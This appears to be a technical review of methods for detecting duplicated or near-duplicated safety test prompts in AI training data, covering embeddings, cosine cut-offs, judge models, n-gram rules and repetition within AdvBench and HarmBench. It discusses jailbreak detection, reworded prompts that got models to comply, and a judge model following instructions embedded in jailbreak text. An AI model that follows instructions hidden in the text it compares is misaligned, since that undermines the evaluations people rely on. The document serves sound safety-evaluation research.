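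The lower figure comes from the internal vectors of the language models under attack, taken at the last token of the prompt. The paper calls these "sentence embeddings", but the models had no contrastive training for comparing texts, so the figure is not a result about sentence encoders. The benign prompts were also ordinary instructions from a general dataset, so topic and intent were again confounded.

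The average of 0.62 also combines very different results. The F1 was 1.00 on all five models for jailbreaks in an encoded format, but averaged 0.19 for jailbreaks collected from the internet. An encoded prompt looks unlike any ordinary instruction, so the perfect score probably came from detecting the format.

The researchers' own method uses a direction instead of a location, as in the audit of responses. It subtracts the average benign vector from a prompt's vector and checks whether the remainder points in the direction that separates harmful from benign prompts. It does a similar check with the direction that separates jailbreaks from plain harmful requests, and flags only prompts that pass both thresholds.

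The method flagged an average of only 2% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words. This could mean that it can tell intent from vocabulary, or only that the prompts did not look like jailbreaks. In a more informative experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the harmful content in 850 jailbreak prompts with harmless content and kept the framing. The method still detected harmful content in about 81% of these prompts on two of the five models, and in 3% to 9% on the other three. In some models, then, the direction for harm responds strongly to framing, so the method would need to be checked separately on each model.

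### Prompts for a direct test

None of these studies compares a harmful prompt's paraphrase with its benign counterpart. The most suitable existing dataset for that comparison is OpenSafeIntent, by Uppaal and colleagues, which contains 115 sets of matched benign, ambiguous and malicious prompts.

A researcher could use the malicious version as T and the benign version as C. P is missing because only the ambiguous prompts have paraphrases, so someone would have to paraphrase the malicious versions and check that the paraphrases keep the original intent. For each set, the researcher would then check whether P or C is closer to T.

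The existing prompts allow a weaker version of the test, which checks whether an ambiguous prompt lies closer to its own paraphrases than to the malicious version. An encoder that fails this will probably have trouble with harmful prompts too. Passing is harder to interpret, because the malicious version may add wording that increases the distance regardless of intent.

The prompts are well matched in content. GPT-5.4 wrote them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that the versions in each set had the same task and level of detail. Four human annotators then reviewed the sets and agreed in every case that the three versions had the same topic and that the benign and malicious labels were correct. They also agreed with 97.8% of the "ambiguous" labels and found 92.8% of the prompts natural. The sets cover seven kinds of harm, including fraud, privacy violations and hacking, and six kinds of task,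 such as explaining, planning and troubleshooting, so a researcher could test whether an encoder tracks intent better for some topics than for others.

The wording is less well controlled. To remove duplicates, Uppaal and colleagues dropped prompts that scored above 0.7 on ROUGE-L against another prompt for the same kind of harm and task. T and C score 0.91. If the rule also applied within sets, the dataset contains no twins this close, and the test would be easier than one with minimal edits. Adding XSTest pairs, which are often closer in wording, would reduce this problem.

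With 115 sets, the test could detect only fairly large differences. If an encoder passed on half of them, the standard error would be √(0.5 × 0.5/115), or 4.7 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 41% to 59%. Comparing two encoders on the same sets gives a more precise estimate of their difference, but a lead of two or three points would still be weak evidence that one is better.

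Even an encoder that passed every case would not predict how a language model responds to a paraphrase. Uppaal and colleagues gave 20 language models the paraphrases of the ambiguous prompts. On average, a model gave both safe and unsafe responses within 25% of the paraphrase groups. A novelty score of 0 would correctly identify such paraphrases as the same request, although the model treated them differently.

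### Embedding a summary of the intent

Researchers can change the text they embed instead of looking for an encoder that gives more weight to intent. A language model writes one sentence about what the user wants, and the encoder embeds that sentence in place of the prompt. The sentence might be "The user wants to get into a neighbour's house without permission" for T, and "The user wants to open their own front door without a key" for C.

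Embedding these summaries should give intent more weight, because the purpose takes up most of each sentence. It should also reduce the effect of differences in wording, language and framing, because the same model writes every summary in a similar style. A summary of W would leave out the story and keep the request, so the encoder would not truncate or dilute the request. But the two summaries above are both about getting through a door without a key, so the encoder might still place them close together.

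The main risk is a wrong or inconsistent summary. Ferrao and colleagues collected 1,724 human-written descriptions of the intent behind 1,275 difficult prompts, some of which had more than one annotator. They used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to compare descriptions of the same prompt. Two human descriptions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, while descriptions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, averaged 0.50 against the human ones.

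These values would cause serious errors in a novelty score. If one person summarized the training prompts and another summarized the test prompts, an exact copy would have an average novelty score of 0.38 against its original. Using Llama for one set and people for the other would raise that to 0.50. Using one model with fixed settings for both sets solves the problem for exact copies, since identical prompts then get identical summaries, but not for paraphrases, because the model may emphasize different details in each.

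The figures probably overstate the problem for simple prompts. Ferrao and colleagues chose prompts that were hard for a group of classifiers to label, and 70% of them were labeled adversarial in the source dataset, meaning they were designed to mislead a safety system. Summaries of one-line questions about locks should be more consistent. Newer language models may also describe intent better than Llama-3.1-8B.

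A summary can also remove important uncertainty about a prompt's intent. A model might summarize P as an attempted break-in or as a neighbour's request for help after someone has lost a key. The first summary would make P nearly identical to T and the second would make it look new, so the novelty score would depend on which one the model produced. A researcher could check for this problem by generating several summaries of each prompt and reporting how much the score varies.

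Ferrao and colleagues used the descriptions to train safety classifiers, not to measure novelty. A model they rewarded for describing the user's intent accurately had the best average result on five safety benchmarks. This suggests that stating the intent helps a model judge whether a prompt is harmful, but it doesn't show that embeddings of such statements would rank P above C.

Instruction-following encoders are an alternative that takes less work because they need no summaries. A researcher could put an instruction such as "Represent what the user wants to achieve" before every training and test prompt. The instruction might make the embeddings reflect intent more, but an encoder trained mainly for search and general similarity may have had few training examples in which one word turns a harmful request into a harmless one.

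Fine-tuning could supply those examples. In each training example, T would be the anchor, P the positive and C a hard negative, so the loss would directly reward the encoder for passing the test. The researcher would need to reserve whole topics for testing. Otherwise the encoder could pass by learning to place "neighbour's" and "own" far apart, without becoming better at recognizing intent in questions about fraud or harassment.

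## Can a cut-off or a judge model separate duplicates from new prompts?

A researcher building a test has to decide whether to keep each prompt. The simplest method is a cut-off, the similarity value above which two prompts count as duplicates. Another is a judge model, a language model asked whether two texts contain the same request. The most detailed evaluations of both methods use mathematics problems and programming tasks, where people can more easily agree on what counts as the same question.

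### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are duplicates. Recall is the share of duplicates that a method flags. Suppose 100 of 2,000 test prompts repeat a training prompt, and a cut-off flags 200 prompts, including 80 of the repeats. Its precision is 80/200, or 0.40, and its recall is 80/100, or 0.80. Lowering the cut-off never lowers recall, but it usually lowers precision.

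Precision also depends on how common duplicates are. If only 20 of the 2,000 prompts were repeats, the cut-off with the same error rates would flag 16 repeats and about 125 other prompts, and its precision would fall to 0.11. Precision measured on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to precision on another where duplicates are rarer.

### An audit of mathematics training data

Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, compared eight rules for finding copies of questions from six benchmarks in 16 public collections of mathematics problems. The benchmarks contain 1,949 questions, and the collections contain about 1.67 million training items.

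A search found 21,796 candidate pairs with similar wording or embeddings. Two reviewers labelled 594 of these pairs without seeing the similarity scores, the source of the training item or each other's labels. They agreed on 89.4% of the pairs, and a third pass settled the other 63. A pair counted as a duplicate if both texts posed the same problem, even in different words, or if the training item gave away the solution to the benchmark question. Pairs with the same story but different numbers did not count as duplicates.

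Xin used 448 of the pairs to choose a cut-off and held out the other 146 to test it. The two sets shared no benchmark questions, and three of the collections appeared only in the held-out set. The lexical rule flagged exact matches, pairs with at least 50% coverage by 13-grams, and pairs with a MinHash similarity of at least 0.7. The cosine rules flagged all of these plus every pair above a given cosine similarity.

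| Rule | Calibration precision | Calibration recall | Held-out precision | Held-out recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Lexical | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Lexical, or cosine of at least 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| Lexical, or cosine of at least 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Lexical, or cosine of at least 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
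| Judge-based | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

None of the five cosine cut-offs that Xin tried reached 0.90 on both precision and recall in the held-out part. At 0.80, about five out of six flagged pairs were different problems. At 0.95, most flagged pairs were duplicates, but the cut-off missed more than a third of all duplicates.

Precision at the 0.95 cut-off also differed widely between the two parts, at 0.82 in the held-out part and 0.21 in the calibration part. The published figures imply that about 11% of the held-out candidates were duplicates, compared with 4% of the calibration candidates. This difference explains only some of the gap in precision, because the held-out error rates would still give a precision of 0.61 if 4% of the candidates were duplicates.

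Before any labelling, Xin committed to choosing the lowest cut-off with a precision of at least 0.90 in the calibration part, counting undecided pairs as errors. No cut-off qualified, and none could have, because every cosine rule also flagged all the pairs that the lexical rule flagged. With the sample weighted to represent all candidates, the calibration part had about 235 duplicates, and the lexical rule alone produced 285 false alarms. Even a cosine cut-off that caught every remaining duplicate and added no false alarms would have had a precision of only 235/(235 + 285), or 0.45.

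The pairs that cosine similarity added to the lexical rule are more informative about embeddings. At a cut-off of 0.95, about a third of these pairs in the calibration part were duplicates, compared with more than 95% in the held-out part. Both samples were small, but someone who had looked only at the held-out collections would have trusted this cut-off far too much on the calibration collections.

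The recall figures cover only the candidate pairs that the search retrieved. A pair had to share enough wording or have a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 to become a candidate, so a recall of 0.99 at a cut-off of 0.80 is almost guaranteed. The count for every rule, including the judge-based one, would miss a thoroughly reworded duplicate with a similarity of 0.7.

The judge-based rule, which combined the judge's verdicts with other tests, did best in both parts. It flagged exact matches and any pair where the judge had found that the two problems were the same or that the training problem included the benchmark question. It flagged pairs the judge had not seen if they met strict cut-offs for shared wording, or if they had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 and the same final answer. Xin reports only the combined result, so it is unclear how much the judge contributed. If undecided pairs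 count as errors, the rule's precision falls to 0.81 in the calibration part and 0.94 in the held-out part.

A training item that seems wrongly removed on the basis of one match may have another match that justifies the removal, so the reviewers also examined every candidate match for 80 items. The rule with a cosine cut-off of 0.80 removed 59 of them, 52 wrongly. The judge-based rule removed six, with no confirmed mistakes and one undecided case. Six removals are too few to show that the judge-based rule is safe, because even if 39% of its removals were wrong, a random six would contain no mistakes about one time in 20.

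### Semantic duplicates in programming data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates of questions from two programming tests, CodeForces (competition problems with long descriptions) and MBPP (short Python exercises). They embedded all the post-training data and a 1% sample of the general training data. For each test question, they took close matches by cosine similarity and had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, judge whether each pair was a duplicate. The larger Gemini 3 Pro then checked the pairs that Flash had flagged.

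No single standard method removed more than 6.5% of the confirmed duplicates. A search for shared strings of 50 characters removed that share on CodeForces. On MBPP, each method removed less than 0.3%. All the methods combined removed 10.9% on CodeForces and 0.6% on MBPP.

These figures probably exaggerate how badly wording-based methods would do on safety prompts. Olmo 3's developers had already decontaminated their data, which may have removed duplicates with obvious shared wording. The study also defines duplicates very broadly, to include any training item that teaches a model what it needs to solve the test question. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two texts described different problems that the same algorithm solves. Only 10% and 19%, respectively, were ordinary rewordings in the same language.

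The broad definition also helps explain why cosine similarity looks better here than in the mathematics audit. Among the sampled pairs, duplicates were almost absent below a similarity of 0.35, became much more common between 0.4 and 0.7, and made up 60% to 85% of pairs above 0.8. In the audit, most pairs flagged at 0.80 were not duplicates. But the audit's reviewers did not count problems that differed only in their numbers as duplicates, and the judge in the programming study would probably have counted many of them. The two studies also used different encoders and different kinds of text, so a similarity of 0.8 in one is not equivalent to 0.8 in the other.

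Only 28.4% of CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their closest match, whereas about 76% had one among their top 100 matches. A novelty score based only on the closest match would therefore often be based on a text that isn't a duplicate. The score might still be low, because that text is closer than the duplicate. But for more than 60% of the CodeForces problems with a duplicate in the top 100, a person or judge model given only the closest pair would see two different problems and conclude that the test question was new.

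The problem may be smaller for one-line safety prompts. On MBPP, whose tasks are much shorter, the closest match was a duplicate for about 90% of them. But the corpus contained so many duplicates of these simple tasks that one was likely to rank first.

### Does being close matter if the text is not a duplicate?

A cut-off marks a test prompt as suspect if any training prompt is similar enough to it. To see whether similarity alone raises scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate training texts closest to the test questions and found no clear gain on any of three tests.

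On MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, accuracy was 66.0% before training and either 65.3% or 68.6% after training on close texts, depending on their source. Training on duplicates raised it to between 85% and 88%. But no text in the corpus had a cosine similarity to a MuSR question much above 0.4, so even the "close" texts were not very similar to the questions. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, training on close texts lowered accuracy from 36.9% to 22.9%, perhaps because most of those texts were much easier puzzles.

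MBPP is a fairer comparison because its close texts were much more similar to the questions. Training on close non-duplicates raised accuracy only from 46.4% to 48.8%. Training on duplicates of half the questions raised it to 55.1% on that half and 53.6% on the other half. However, each figure has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the difference between 48.8% and 53.6% could easily be due to chance. The results suggest that training on similar texts that aren't duplicates does little to raise scores, but the evidence is weakest for MBPP, where the texts were most similar.

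They also show that training on duplicates of some test questions can raise accuracy on the rest, a problem that no duplicate detector can solve. On MuSR, training on duplicates of half the questions raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves. In a more realistic experiment, each question in one half had four duplicates per 10,000 training examples. After ten passes over the data, all three models tested scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than after clean training.

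If refusals behave similarly, a safety prompt with no duplicate in the training set could still be easier for a model that was trained on versions of other prompts from the same test. The prompt's own novelty score would not show this, so researchers should also report what share of the whole test has duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend adding a related control test, which for safety could be a set of prompts from an independent source.

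### How often does a judge model make mistakes?

Spiesberger and colleagues checked their first judge against a sample of 190 items they had labelled by hand. It correctly identified at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same task. It did worse when the test question was a special case of the training question, missing 30.4% of these pairs on CodeForces and 16.5% on MBPP. It wrongly labelled at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates as duplicates.

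Safety prompts can be related in the same way. A training prompt that asks for a complete guide to breaking into houses covers the request in T, the running example about picking the lock on a neighbour's front door. A judge model might label these as different requests because one is much broader. Researchers need to decide in advance whether such a pair counts as a duplicate.

When duplicates are rare, even a judge with a low false-alarm rate can accept more non-duplicates than duplicates. Suppose that 1% of the retrieved pairs are duplicates and that a judge accepts 96% of these and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 pairs, it would correctly accept 96 and wrongly accept 495, for a precision of 0.16. This is a good reason to have a second judge check only the pairs that the first one accepts.

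The researchers also trained two smaller models on their judge's labels. Their precision was about 97% on both tests, and their recall was 84% on CodeForces and 89% on MBPP. These figures measure agreement with the original judge, so they don't show whether the smaller models may have copied its mistakes. A quarter of the pairs in this check were duplicates, and precision would be lower in a search that returns a smaller share of duplicates.

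### Why the developers of Tülu 3 preferred n-grams

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tried matching whole strings, n-grams and embeddings to clean the training data for a family of open language models. They found n-grams the most useful. Embeddings could in principle find paraphrases, but the researchers had difficulty telling paraphrases from texts that were only similar in distribution. For example, two questions about locks may share a style and vocabulary but ask for different things.

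They flagged a test prompt when its 8-gram coverage exceeded 50%, as Weerawardhena and colleagues did. They counted a training dataset as contaminated only if it overlapped with more than 2% of the prompts in any one test, so a few repeats could remain. *Optimsyn* later used the same toolkit to check its data for leaks.

The mathematics audit supports their criticism of embeddings. A cosine cut-off of 0.80 found nearly all the duplicate candidates, but it also returned a large number of different problems. The lexical rule was no substitute, because it missed 70% of the duplicates in the held-out part and had a precision of only 0.18 in the calibration part. The programming study found even lower recall for wording-based methods, though under its broad definition. These results are a good reason not to use a cosine cut-off alone, but they do not justify relying on n-grams alone.

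The disagreement is partly about what counts as a duplicate. Lambert and colleagues count it as a success that n-gram matching found mathematics problems that differed only in their numbers, while Xin counts the same kind of match as a false alarm. Either choice can be reasonable, because a model that has seen a problem with other numbers may know the method but still has to work out a new answer.

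For safety prompts, the closest equivalent is the benign twin C, which asks about the user's own front door. The 8-gram rule flags C, so a researcher who adopted the rule would lose a prompt that helps show whether the model has learned more than the wording of T.

Lambert and colleagues also applied their rule to safety data. After checking for overlap with their safety tests, they removed 0.7% of WildJailbreak, 1.1% of WildGuardMix and 5.4% of a set of real conversations with GPT-4. They don't report precision or recall for these removals, so the percentages don't measure how many paraphrases remained or how many benign twins the rule removed.

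### Layered pipelines

A layered pipeline finds possible duplicates with methods that need little compute, then checks them with one that needs more. A judge model could not check all 100 million pairs formed by 2,000 test prompts and 50,000 training prompts. If an encoder retrieves the 20 nearest training prompts for each test prompt, only 40,000 pairs remain. Yang and colleagues' detector works this way, and other pipelines add searches for shared wording.

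Weerawardhena and colleagues compared a test of 500 cybersecurity questions with the Tülu 3 training data in four steps. They searched for exact matches, then for overlapping 8-grams, then for similar embeddings, and finally had a judge model check the matches from the embedding search. Exact matching and 8-grams flagged none of the questions. The embedding search flagged 140 (28%), and the judge confirmed three (0.6% of the test).

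The researchers suggest that the encoder confused shared technical vocabulary with shared content, possibly because it had seen little security text in training. The Tülu 3 developers describe the same difficulty. The researchers also say that the judge checked only a subset of the matches, which may explain some of the drop.

A loose cut-off can do more harm to a small test set than to a large training set. Removing 1% of 1.67 million mathematics problems leaves plenty of training data, but removing 140 of 500 test questions would discard more than a quarter of the test. If the judge was right and saw every match, nearly all of those 140 questions would be removed by mistake.

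Some of the training data contained known copies, which gives a rough check on recall. One dataset was built from a cybersecurity benchmark's tasks. For one part of that benchmark, exact matching found copies of 83.1% of the questions, while the judge confirmed matches for 74.9%, so at least 8% of the questions had an exact copy but no confirmed match. A pipeline should keep exact matches even when the judge does not confirm them.

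Every layer can also miss the same duplicate. The embedding search, as described, ignores pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95, on the assumption that exact matching already finds them. "How do I pick the latch on my neighbour's front door?" is not an exact match for T and shares no 8-gram with it, so if an encoder gave the pair a similarity of 0.96, no layer would flag it. A safer design would have no upper limit and would send everything except exact copies to the judge.

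### What may not carry over to safety prompts

Solving two mathematics problems usually shows whether they are equivalent, but requests have no such test because people may disagree about what the user wants. The judge-based rule in the mathematics audit also used matching final answers for some pairs, but safety prompts usually have no final answer to compare.

The programming study counts a training problem as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem. By the same definition, a safety test prompt would be a duplicate if learning to refuse a training prompt were enough to refuse it. That would be circular, because a test of generalization is meant to find out whether learning to refuse one prompt leads a model to refuse another. Researchers need a definition based on the requests themselves, such as one that counts two prompts as duplicates if answering them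 would serve the same harmful goal.

Benign twins may also be harder for a judge than ordinary non-duplicates. The programming study's false-alarm rates come from tasks that are unrelated or only partly overlap, so they give little indication of how often a judge would label T and C as the same request. None of the four studies measured this. The mathematics audit also covered only English problems, so its results may not hold for translated prompts.

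The prompts can also interfere with the judge. A jailbreak often contains instructions to a model, and the judge may follow them instead of comparing the prompts. The judge may also refuse to discuss a harmful request. Mathematics and programming tasks rarely cause either problem, so a judge that did well on them could still fail on a safety dataset.

### How to calibrate a detector for safety prompts

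A researcher can measure these errors on labelled pairs of safety prompts. The pairs should include the cases hardest to separate, as in this set for T.

| Kind of pair | Prompt to compare with T | Duplicate of T? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | P: "What is a way into the house next door without a key?" | Yes |
| New framing | W, which contains T inside a story | Yes |
| Benign twin | C: "How do I pick the lock on my own front door?" | No |
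| Same-topic harm | "How do I jam my neighbour's lock so that he can't get in?" | No |

The last prompt is harmful and concerns the same lock, but an answer would serve a different goal. Without pairs like this, a detector could score well just by recognizing harmful questions about locks.

Two people should label each pair without seeing any scores or each other's labels, and should be able to mark a pair as uncertain. A third person can settle disagreements. A set written for this purpose will contain far more duplicates than a real search returns, so the researcher should also label a random sample of retrieved pairs to estimate precision.

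The researcher then divides the labelled pairs into two parts, one for choosing the cut-off and one for testing it. All variants of a training prompt belong in the same part, because otherwise the test part would contain near-copies of the pairs used to choose the cut-off. Following Xin, the researcher can also reserve whole source datasets for testing. Reserving whole topics would show whether a cut-off chosen on burglary and fraud also works on harassment.

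The researcher then sets a target, chooses the cut-off on the first part and tests it once on the second. If no cut-off meets the target, the researcher should report that instead of lowering the target. The second part must be large enough for a useful estimate. If a detector flags 100 pairs there and 90 are duplicates, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 0.03, so the true precision could plausibly be between 0.84 and 0.96.

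When a judge model checks the results, the cut-off should favour recall, because the judge can reject a false match but cannot recover a duplicate that the search missed. For the same reason, the search should return several neighbours for each test prompt, by both wording and embedding similarity. The researcher can start with 10 from each and increase the number until the judge no longer finds duplicates for additional test prompts.

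More neighbours also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly accepted 5% of non-duplicates and its errors were independent, a new prompt compared with 20 neighbours would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of being marked as a duplicate. In practice, many neighbours will be easy to reject, but a person or second judge should still check every accepted pair before the researcher removes a test prompt.

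The judge model should be instructed to compare the intent of the two prompts. It can first generate a description of what the user would achieve with an answer to each prompt, then classify the two goals as the same or different. It should ignore differences in wording, language and framing, and treat any instructions inside the prompts as text to compare. Running each pair again in reverse order shows whether the result depends on the order.

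The researcher should report the judge's errors separately for each kind of pair. A judge with 95% accuracy could still wrongly accept half of the benign twins if they make up only a tenth of the sample.

Known error rates also allow a correction to the total. Suppose that, counted over whole test prompts, the pipeline detects 90% of those with a duplicate and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If it flags 12% of a test, the estimated share with duplicates is

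(0.12 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.08.

This estimate is valid only if the error rates on the test match those on the labelled sample. It corrects the total but does not identify which flags are wrong.

Refusals by the judge need a separate category. If the software records a refusal as "not a duplicate", it will count prompts harmful enough to trigger a refusal as new, even if they are duplicates. The researcher can try another judge or have a person read those pairs, and should report how many remain undecided. For example, in a test of 400 prompts with 30 confirmed duplicates and 20 undecided cases, the share of detected duplicates is between 7.5% and 12.5%.

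## How much do existing safety prompt sets repeat themselves?

A duplicate detector compares test prompts with training prompts, but public safety datasets also repeat requests internally and borrow them from one another. A test set with internal repetition contains fewer distinct requests than its size suggests. Because of borrowing, the same request can appear in both training and test data, even when the two come from different datasets.

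### Near-copies in AdvBench and HarmBench

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) measured repetition in AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that many safety studies use. They embedded AdvBench's 520 prompts and the 200 prompts in HarmBench's standard set with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, then calculated the cosine similarity of every pair within each set. They counted a prompt as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other prompt in its set reached a cut-off. For comparison, they took random samples of the same sizes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

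At a similarity cut-off of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench prompts were nearly identical to another prompt in the set. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the GSM8K sample. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% duplicates at 0.85, compared with 3.5% in its GSM8K sample. Keeping one prompt from each group of duplicates at a cut-off of 0.9 reduced AdvBench to 207 prompts and removed none from HarmBench.

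Golchin and Wetter call GSM8K a lenient baseline, because real attacks should be more unusual than ordinary mathematics problems, but it is strict in another respect. A GSM8K problem is usually a short story with its own people, objects and numbers, while an AdvBench prompt is a single instruction, often with a stock opening. For example, "Write a tutorial on how to pick locks" and "Write a tutorial on how to forge signatures" share six of their eight words, so the crude encoder that only counts shared words gives them a similarity of 0.75. If 40 different words followed the same opening in each text, the similarity would be 0.13. Short prompts with a common template can therefore look like duplicates even when the requests differ.

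HarmBench is a better baseline for AdvBench, since it also consists of harmful requests. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, about 89% of AdvBench prompts were duplicates, compared with only 16% of HarmBench prompts. AdvBench is larger, which gives each prompt more chances to match another, but size has a small effect here: duplicates made up about 6% of a 520-problem GSM8K sample and 3.5% of a 200-problem one. A shared subject can't explain most of the gap either, so AdvBench must be unusually repetitive in its wording, its requests or both.

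Two other papers support this. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 24 of AdvBench's 520 prompts ask for bomb-making instructions. *JailBreakV* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares the average similarity of the prompts within eight datasets. AdvBench had the highest value, at 0.33, while HarmBench had 0.19. Souly and colleagues attribute AdvBench's repetition to the use of language models to write it, since they tend to produce repetitive prompts. That is probably part of the explanation, although one hand-written set in Luo and colleagues' comparison scored 0.30.

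The true number of different requests in AdvBench could be higher than 207 if the encoder merged different requests, or lower if it missed reworded ones. For example, "Write a tutorial on how to pick locks" and "Write a tutorial on how to pick pockets" concern different crimes, but they differ in only one word, and an encoder might well give them a similarity above 0.9. People would have to label a sample of the pairs to find out whether 207 is too high or too low.

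Golchin and Wetter also found that models that refused nearly all the original prompts complied with most of the reworded versions, so refusal rates on these datasets may poorly predict how models respond to the same requests worded differently.

### What happens in a random split

Researchers often split a dataset at random, for example into 80% for training and 20% for testing. With that split, if a test prompt has one near-copy in the dataset, the copy has an 80% chance of being in the training set. If it has two near-copies, the chance that at least one is in the training set is about 96%.

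A random 80/20 split of AdvBench would put 104 prompts in the test set. Over 45% of the prompts have a near-identical match at the 0.95 similarity threshold, and a test prompt's match has about an 80% chance of being in the training set. On average, at least 36% of the test prompts (0.45 × 0.8), or about 37, would therefore have a near-identical training prompt.

Suppose that a model refuses 95% of the requests it has seen in almost the same words and 60% of the others. Its refusal rate on this test would be

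0.36 × 0.95 + 0.64 × 0.60 = 0.73.

The researcher would report a 73% refusal rate, although the model refuses only 60% of the prompts without a near-copy. Repeating the experiment with another random split would not expose the problem, because the result would be similar.

The remedy is to group the duplicates first and put each group entirely on one side of the split. But groups can become very large. If A is close to B and B is close to C, all three end up together even if A and C are not similar. In a dataset as repetitive as AdvBench, a low similarity cut-off could join most of the prompts into a few groups and leave no sensible way to split them. A higher cut-off avoids this but lets more paraphrases end up on opposite sides of the split.

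### How many separate requests a test contains

Repetition within a test set matters even if no test prompt resembles the training data. A novelty score doesn't detect it because the score compares each test prompt only with the training set, so fifty versions of one new request would all score as new.

Suppose a test has 100 prompts and a model refuses 80 of them. If the prompts are independent, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points. If the test instead consists of 20 requests in five versions each, and the model always treats the five versions alike, there are only 20 independent results and the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/20), or 8.9 points.

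Real models are not that consistent. If each request has *m* versions and the results for two versions of the same request have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of prompts is

*n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of prompts. With 100 prompts, five versions and a correlation of 0.5, it is 100/3, or 33. The inconsistent responses to paraphrases that Uppaal and colleagues found suggest that the correlation is below 1, at least for ambiguous requests.

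Repetition lowers the effective number of requests more when the groups are unequal in size. A test with 50 versions of one request and 50 other requests contains 51 different requests. But if the model treats all the versions alike, the effective number is 100²/(50² + 50), or about 4, because one request determines half of the score. AdvBench has a milder form of this problem. The 24 bomb prompts make up 4.6% of the dataset, so a model that learned to refuse this request could gain up to 4.6 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for a request that occurs once.

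Golchin and Wetter avoid this by testing on one random prompt from each group. A researcher who also wants to know whether a model still refuses when a request is reworded can keep every version, average the results within each group, and then average across groups. This gives each request equal weight and still lets the researcher see how results vary within a group.

### Holding out whole datasets

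Many researchers test on datasets they did not train on, assuming that different sources contain different prompts. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, combined prompts from seven public sources, removed near-duplicates with MinHash and kept about 43,000. They used 41,000 to work out how to adjust a model's internal vectors towards safer output, and held out the other 2,000. The method does not retrain the model, but the 41,000 prompts serve the same purpose as a training set. They also tested on prompts from four other sources, which they describe as disjoint from the first seven.

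The sources overlap in content, although they have different names. Their own papers and one later audit show how several of them are related.

| Dataset | Role in *Chain of Risk* | Where some of its prompts come from |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | construction | AdvBench (18%), HarmBench and a related competition (27%) |
| StrongREJECT | construction | AdvBench (10%), a question set by Shen and colleagues (10%) |
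| JailBreakV | construction | AdvBench, BeaverTails, Anthropic's HH data, the Shen set |
| BeaverTails | construction | Anthropic's HH data |
| AdvBench | held out | written by a language model |
| SALAD-Bench | held out | AdvBench, Anthropic's red-team data, the Shen set |

The figures for JailbreakBench come from the paper *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024). *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of Anthropic's HH data, traces BeaverTails to that data. *SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) lists the public datasets from which its team gathered questions before generating more with a fine-tuned model.

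AdvBench prompts reached the construction pool through three other datasets: JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakV. JailbreakBench takes 18 of its 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, and Golchin and Wetter count 25 StrongREJECT prompts taken directly from it. If these don't overlap, they make up 43 of AdvBench's 520 prompts, or about 8%, before counting any from JailbreakV. The share of AdvBench prompts with a close match in the pool could be much larger because AdvBench is so repetitive. For example, a single bomb prompt in the pool would match all 24 of the bomb prompts in AdvBench.

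MinHash might not have caught this. The researchers removed duplicates from both collections in the same way but do not describe comparing the two. Even a direct comparison would miss many matches, because JailBreakV places its requests inside longer jailbreak prompts, as with T inside W.

The random split within the first seven sources has a similar weakness. If a request appears in two framings that MinHash does not match, and one is in the held-out 2,000, the other has about a 95% chance (41/43) of being in the construction pool.

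The adjustment reduced unsafe outputs from the three models by 10.8%, 41.9% and 30.5% on the held-out prompts, and by 18.3%, 39.8% and 48.0% on the four outside sources. The method may generalize well, or the outside sources may be more familiar than their names suggest. The two tests also differ in difficulty. Repeating the outside-source test without the prompts that share an origin with the construction pool would help distinguish these explanations.

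Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *REACT*, also adjust a model's internal vectors, using prompts derived from SORRY-Bench, but they consider the origins of their test prompts more carefully. They treat a test built from SORRY-Bench as related to those prompts and StrongREJECT as an independent source. They found no exact-text overlap with either test, but acknowledge that they did not check for semantic near-duplicates. The share of fully safe outputs rose from 29% to 82% on StrongREJECT and from 47% to 75% on the related test. The larger gain on StrongREJECT is some evidence against simple recall, which would have helped more on the related test, but the model also had more room to improve on StrongREJECT. StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench are also not entirely independent, since Golchin and Wetter list both among the datasets derived from AdvBench and HarmBench.

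Test sets can also supply material for training data. *FalseReject* (2025) describes a dataset meant to reduce unnecessary refusals, with queries generated from networks of entities extracted from eight safety datasets, including HarmBench, JailbreakBench, SORRY-Bench and XSTest. The queries are new, but a model trained on them may already have seen many of XSTest's subjects before being tested on it.

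Removing prompts that appear in several datasets eliminates only some of the repetition. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) combines 1,973 prompts from five benchmarks, including AdvBench and StrongREJECT, and keeps 1,946 after removing repeats across them. The 25 prompts that StrongREJECT took from AdvBench could account for nearly all of the 27 removals. Golchin and Wetter's cut-off of 0.9 would have removed 313 prompts from AdvBench alone.

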